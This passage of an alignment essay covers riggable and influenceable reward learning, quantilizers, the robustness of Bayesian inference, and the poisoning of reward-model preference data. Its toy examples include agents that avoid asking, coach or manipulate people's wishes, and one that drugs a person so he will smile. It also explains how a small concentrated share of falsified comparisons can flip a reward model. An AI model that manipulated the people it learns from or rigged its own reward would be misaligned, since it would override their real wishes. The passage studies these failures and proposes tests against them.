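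Armstrong and colleagues propose having the agent learn from a counterfactual. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function somebody will write in an envelope in an hour has an incentive to write the function itself. Telling it to maximize what somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on removes that incentive, because nothing the agent writes can change what the person would have written.

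The experiment used a small grid where the agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, losing 0.1 points per step. The counterfactual agent treated whatever the mother would say as correct. The standard agent, included for comparison, learned only from answers it actually heard. Each agent was trained 1,000 times.

When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and got 0.9. The standard agent avoided asking, which kept its reward function an even mixture of the two reward functions, and took the money. It valued that at 4.9 but got −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. When the parents' answers were independent, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer. It valued this plan at 5.2 and got 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the counterfactual agent got 5.0.

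The standard agent breaks the expected-posterior rule when it refuses to ask. If an agent is certain that both parents will say "doctor" and that their answer is right, it must already believe that doctor is the right career, so it would gain nothing by avoiding the question.

Designers still have a lot to do in advance under the counterfactual remedy. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that a process based on asking a parent needs a definition of "asking" and of "parent". Being uninfluenceable also doesn't make the learned values good. A program certain from the start that only smiles matter has nothing left to learn, so nobody can influence its learning, but it would still have a reason to drug Anna's father until he smiled.

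### When influence changes what the person wants

The proof assumed that the agent's question doesn't change the father's wishes. But coaching might make him really want the trek. The forecast of 10 is then correct if the true utility is what he wants when he sets off, and 5 too high if it is what he wanted before the coaching.

The program could assign probability w to the hypothesis that his later wishes are the ones that count. Coaching is then worth 10w + 5(1 − w), compared with 6 for asking honestly, so the program coaches him if w exceeds 0.2. In that case, averaging favors influence even though the program has predicted everything correctly.

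*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with reward functions that change as the agent acts. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He scores the first exposure at −100 but, once changed, scores each later one at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at each step, as recommender systems trained on clicks roughly do, will always convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that uses only his initial wishes leaves him alone, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned those wishes, it keeps showing him the theories and locks the wishes in.

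Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which wishes should count. Each one either led to influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that doing nothing was the best action in many settings. They also point out that the same mathematical structure can describe good or bad influence, depending on the situation it represents. More evidence about Bob therefore can't determine which of his wishes should count. A designer has to choose which ones define the true utility before the agent can be right or wrong about it.

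### An opponent who knows the rule

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a failure in which an outside party chooses its own metric after learning the regulator's. Suppose Anna books hotels by a rating that equals true quality plus an error, and good photographs raise the error. An owner who knows this puts the best photographs on the hotels that earn him the most, so he selects on photograph quality multiplied by his profit. Over all hotels, that quantity may be uncorrelated with his profit. But among the highly rated hotels that Anna considers, the two are positively correlated, so her selection serves his goal.

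Armstrong conceded that his 2018 model doesn't really deal with such opponents. In the holiday example, an opponent can exploit even a small amount of trust. Suppose the village is full, so Anna chooses between the hut and the hotel. If she books the hut whenever she sees walking boots, her brother can get the hut by leaving a pair in the hall. If he always does this, she learns nothing about her father from the boots. She forecasts 5 for the hut but gets 0 on average, while the hotel would have averaged 6.

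A Bayesian can reply that Anna's evidence model should include the possibility that her brother planted the boots. If he plants them with probability r, she sees boots with probability 0.6 + 0.4r when her father wants to walk and 0.2 + 0.8r when he wants to rest. She should then prefer the hotel if r exceeds 1/16.

This reply is right, but r depends on what Anna does. If she trusts the boots, her brother has a reason to plant them. If she doesn't, he saves his money, boots become good evidence again, and she ought to trust them. Suppose the hut is worth 10 to him, a pair of boots costs him 3, and he has to buy them before he knows whether their father has bought his own. The only stable arrangement is that he plants boots one time in sixteen and Anna, when she sees boots, books the hut half the time. Planted boots matter only in the 60 percent of cases where the father hasn't bought any,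 so the brother gains 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 on average from planting them, which equals their cost.

In this arrangement, the hut and the hotel both have a posterior mean of about 4.3. Maximizing the posterior mean therefore permits either one and does not determine how often Anna should choose each. If she always broke the tie in favor of the hut, her brother would always plant the boots.

The right evidence model keeps Anna from being fooled, but it doesn't restore the information lost because her brother can plant boots. She averages 6 over all cases, with and without boots, the same as if she ignored boots and always booked the hotel. If her brother couldn't plant boots, she would average 6.4.

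Demski's essay makes a general case for randomizing, on the grounds that adversarial failure belongs to game theory, where mixed strategies, which choose at random with set probabilities, are often useful. He grants that such reasoning is "more or less within the purview of Bayesianism" but objects that the simple argument for averaging doesn't include it. In the comments he adds that the opponent can also arise inside the agent. A search that the agent runs to solve a problem can produce an optimizer with its own goals, and a rich enough set of hypotheses will contain such optimizers.

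The reply that Anna's prior can account for manipulation is also weakest against the most capable opponents. She can allow for planted boots because she has thought of them, but an opponent who understands her evidence model better than she does will look for a trick to which the model gives no probability.

### Choosing at random from the good options

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI, starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, each with its probability. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth.

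The guarantee follows from the definition. The quantilizer never picks an action with more than 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. So for any cost c that is never negative, even one that nobody has described to the agent,

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) × c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a and B(a) is the probability under the base distribution. As MIRI explains, a 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

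Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary holiday bookings is a fraud that costs the customer 1,000. Ordinary booking then loses 0.1 on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most 1 on average. If forged reviews push a fraudulent hotel to the top of the ranking, a maximizer books it and loses the full 1,000.

The post *when to use quantilization* extends the argument to any rule that chooses one fixed action. An adversary can place all of the hidden loss on that action, and the post shows that this also defeats rules that trade expected utility against how unusual an action is. Maximizing posterior mean utility has the same weakness, since it picks a single action unless there is a tie.

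How much quantilizing helps depends on which effects the designer left out. According to the post, it gives the best guarantee when the omitted effects can only be harmful. If the possible harm is limited, either maximizing or imitating the base distribution outright is better, depending on the numbers. If the omitted effects can be hugely good or hugely bad, only imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might drop the actions whose hidden benefits made up for the hidden harms.

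One commenter on Demski's essay objected that quantilizing should fail if value is fragile, since even the best 1 percent of all arrangements of the Earth's atoms would mostly be worthless. Demski answered that the base distribution covers actions or plans, such as random commands to a robot's motors, not arrangements of atoms.

Against an opponent, the larger difficulty is preventing the opponent from altering the base distribution. Suppose a fraudster lists so many fake hotels that they make up a tenth of all listings, and gives them all excellent reviews. A 0.1-quantilizer that uses the listings as its base then books a fake every time. Its guarantee still holds but is useless, because it only limits the probability of booking a fake to ten times the base rate of a tenth, which is 1.

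MIRI reports two further weaknesses that Taylor found, one in repeated games and one where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The weakness in repeated games follows from the same bound. If a disaster requires five particular choices in a row, a 0.1-quantilizer can make that sequence up to 10⁵ times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

Demski likes quantilizing because greater certainty about the utility function justifies a smaller q, so an agent optimizes harder as it becomes surer. If the posterior is exactly right, any q above zero loses some expected utility, unless the options the agent picks from are all equally good. In return, the agent gets a guarantee that holds when the posterior is wrong.

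### Nearly right evidence models

No evidence model is exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake can change the posterior. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) reports that with continuous data the change can be as large as possible. Two analysts whose models are arbitrarily close can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. In the paper's coin example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn from it lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the unfair coin is about 0.91, and slightly wrong guesses about the number and fairness of the other coins barely change that.

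For example, suppose the hundred friends' reports average about 0 and Anna records them to six decimal places. An analyst alters the evidence model so that those exact hundred readings are impossible for every true value outside the range from 9 to 11. Each reading is an interval one millionth wide, so for any true value the alteration moves at most about 4 in 100,000 of the probability. Yet after the reports arrive, only true values from 9 to 11 remain possible, and the posterior mean is just above 9 instead of near 0.

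It is fair to criticize the example because somebody has to build the alteration around the data, and a sensible analyst would reject a model with a hundred tiny gaps in it. But rejecting it relies on the analyst's judgment about which models are sensible, and the analyst can't get that judgment from closeness alone.

Another reply is that whether the alteration is small depends on the measure of closeness. It is tiny in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model to the altered one is infinite, because the altered model rules out readings that the original allows. The follow-up *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014) finds that with unlimited data, posterior results are robust to changes in the prior that are small in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but apparently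 not to changes that are small only in total variation. Abandoning Bayesian inference may not help, since *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) remarks that the brittleness doesn't seem to come mainly from the Bayesian method.

As a practical remedy, Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose conditioning on the true data being close to the recorded data, rather than on the recorded data exactly. In many cases this amounts to raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which gives the data less weight.

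In Anna's normal model, a power of 0.1 makes a hundred reports count as ten. The posterior mean becomes the sum divided by 110, and the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The twenty subtle forgeries now move the estimate by 0.36, which is a little more than one stated standard deviation instead of four. The single report raised by 1,010 still moves it by about 9.2. The remedy therefore corrects the agent's overconfidence about small corruptions but does almost nothing against a large one. Protecting against a large corruption requires an evidence model with heavy tails.

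Collecting more reports can make the model more certain of a wrong value. Owhadi and colleagues restate a known result that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian with a wrong model converges on whichever of its hypotheses fits the data best. If a tenth of all reports are forged and lie 5 above the truth, Anna's normal model converges on a value 0.5 too high. With 10,000 reports, the model's standard deviation is 0.01, so the error is fifty standard deviations.

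Owhadi and colleagues suggest that learning and robustness conflict. The subtle forgeries are an example, since any evidence model that excludes reports 2 above the truth would also exclude many honest ones.

### What averaging adds to the evidence model

Averaging can still help a little against manipulated evidence. Suppose the village is available again, worth 8 whatever Anna's father wants, and her brother plants several signs that their father likes walking. Each sign has probability 0.6 if their father wants to walk and 0.2 if he wants to rest. One version of Anna takes the signs at face value, and the other assigns a 5 percent probability to her brother having planted all of them.

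| Planted signs | Probability of walking, at face value | What she books | Probability of walking, with 5 percent suspicion | What she books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | Village | 0.72 | Village |
| 2 | 0.90 | Village or hut (a tie) | 0.82 | Village |
| 3 | 0.96 | Hut | 0.82 | Village |
| 5 | 0.996 | Hut | 0.71 | Village |
| 10 | 0.99998 | Hut | 0.53 | Village |

An agent that acted only on its most probable hypothesis would book the hut after a single planted sign. Averaging protects the trusting Anna until the third sign, because a good compromise exists and a little forged evidence leaves some probability on the other hypothesis. But each sign triples the odds in the forger's favor, so a forger can always overcome this protection with a few more.

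The suspicious Anna never books the hut. Ten signs in a row would be unlikely even if her father loved walking, so she takes them as evidence that her brother planted them, and her probabilities move back toward one half. She uses the same averaging rule as the trusting Anna but a different model of the evidence. Her 5 percent suspicion would protect her less if her brother planted signs only occasionally, or in ways that looked like independent evidence.

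The same distinction applies to the human comparisons that developers use to train reward models. The mislabeled comparisons in the experiments of Coste and colleagues did not favor any particular answer. Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. If 60 percent of people prefer one answer to another, flipping a random quarter of the labels leaves 55 percent. Deliberate errors are more harmful because they can be concentrated. If comparisons on one topic make up 1 percent of the data, falsifying a fifth of those, or 0.2 percent of the total, can reduce a 60 percent preference on that topic to 40 percent. An ensemble trained on the same comparisons would share the mistake.

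An evaluator could measure an agent's protection against manipulated evidence by letting an opponent who knows the agent's evidence model forge a growing share of its evidence. At each level of forgery, the evaluator would compare the agent's forecasts with results from a trusted source that the opponent can't alter. Testing agents with the same evidence model but different choice rules would measure how much protection averaging adds, and varying the evidence model under one choice rule would measure how much the protection depends on the model. The results would hold only for opponents about as resourceful as the one in the test.

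Detecting the agent's own influence requires a different test. An evaluator could have the agent ask many people about their wishes, choosing at random how each person is asked, and then average the agent's beliefs for each way of asking. By the expected-posterior rule, the averages should agree, apart from chance. In the coaching example, they would be 1/2 for honest questions and 1 for coached ones, so the agent would fail. An agent that reversed people's answers would pass, as the chess example would, so the evaluator also has to check individual beliefs against what people choose when the agent isn't involved.
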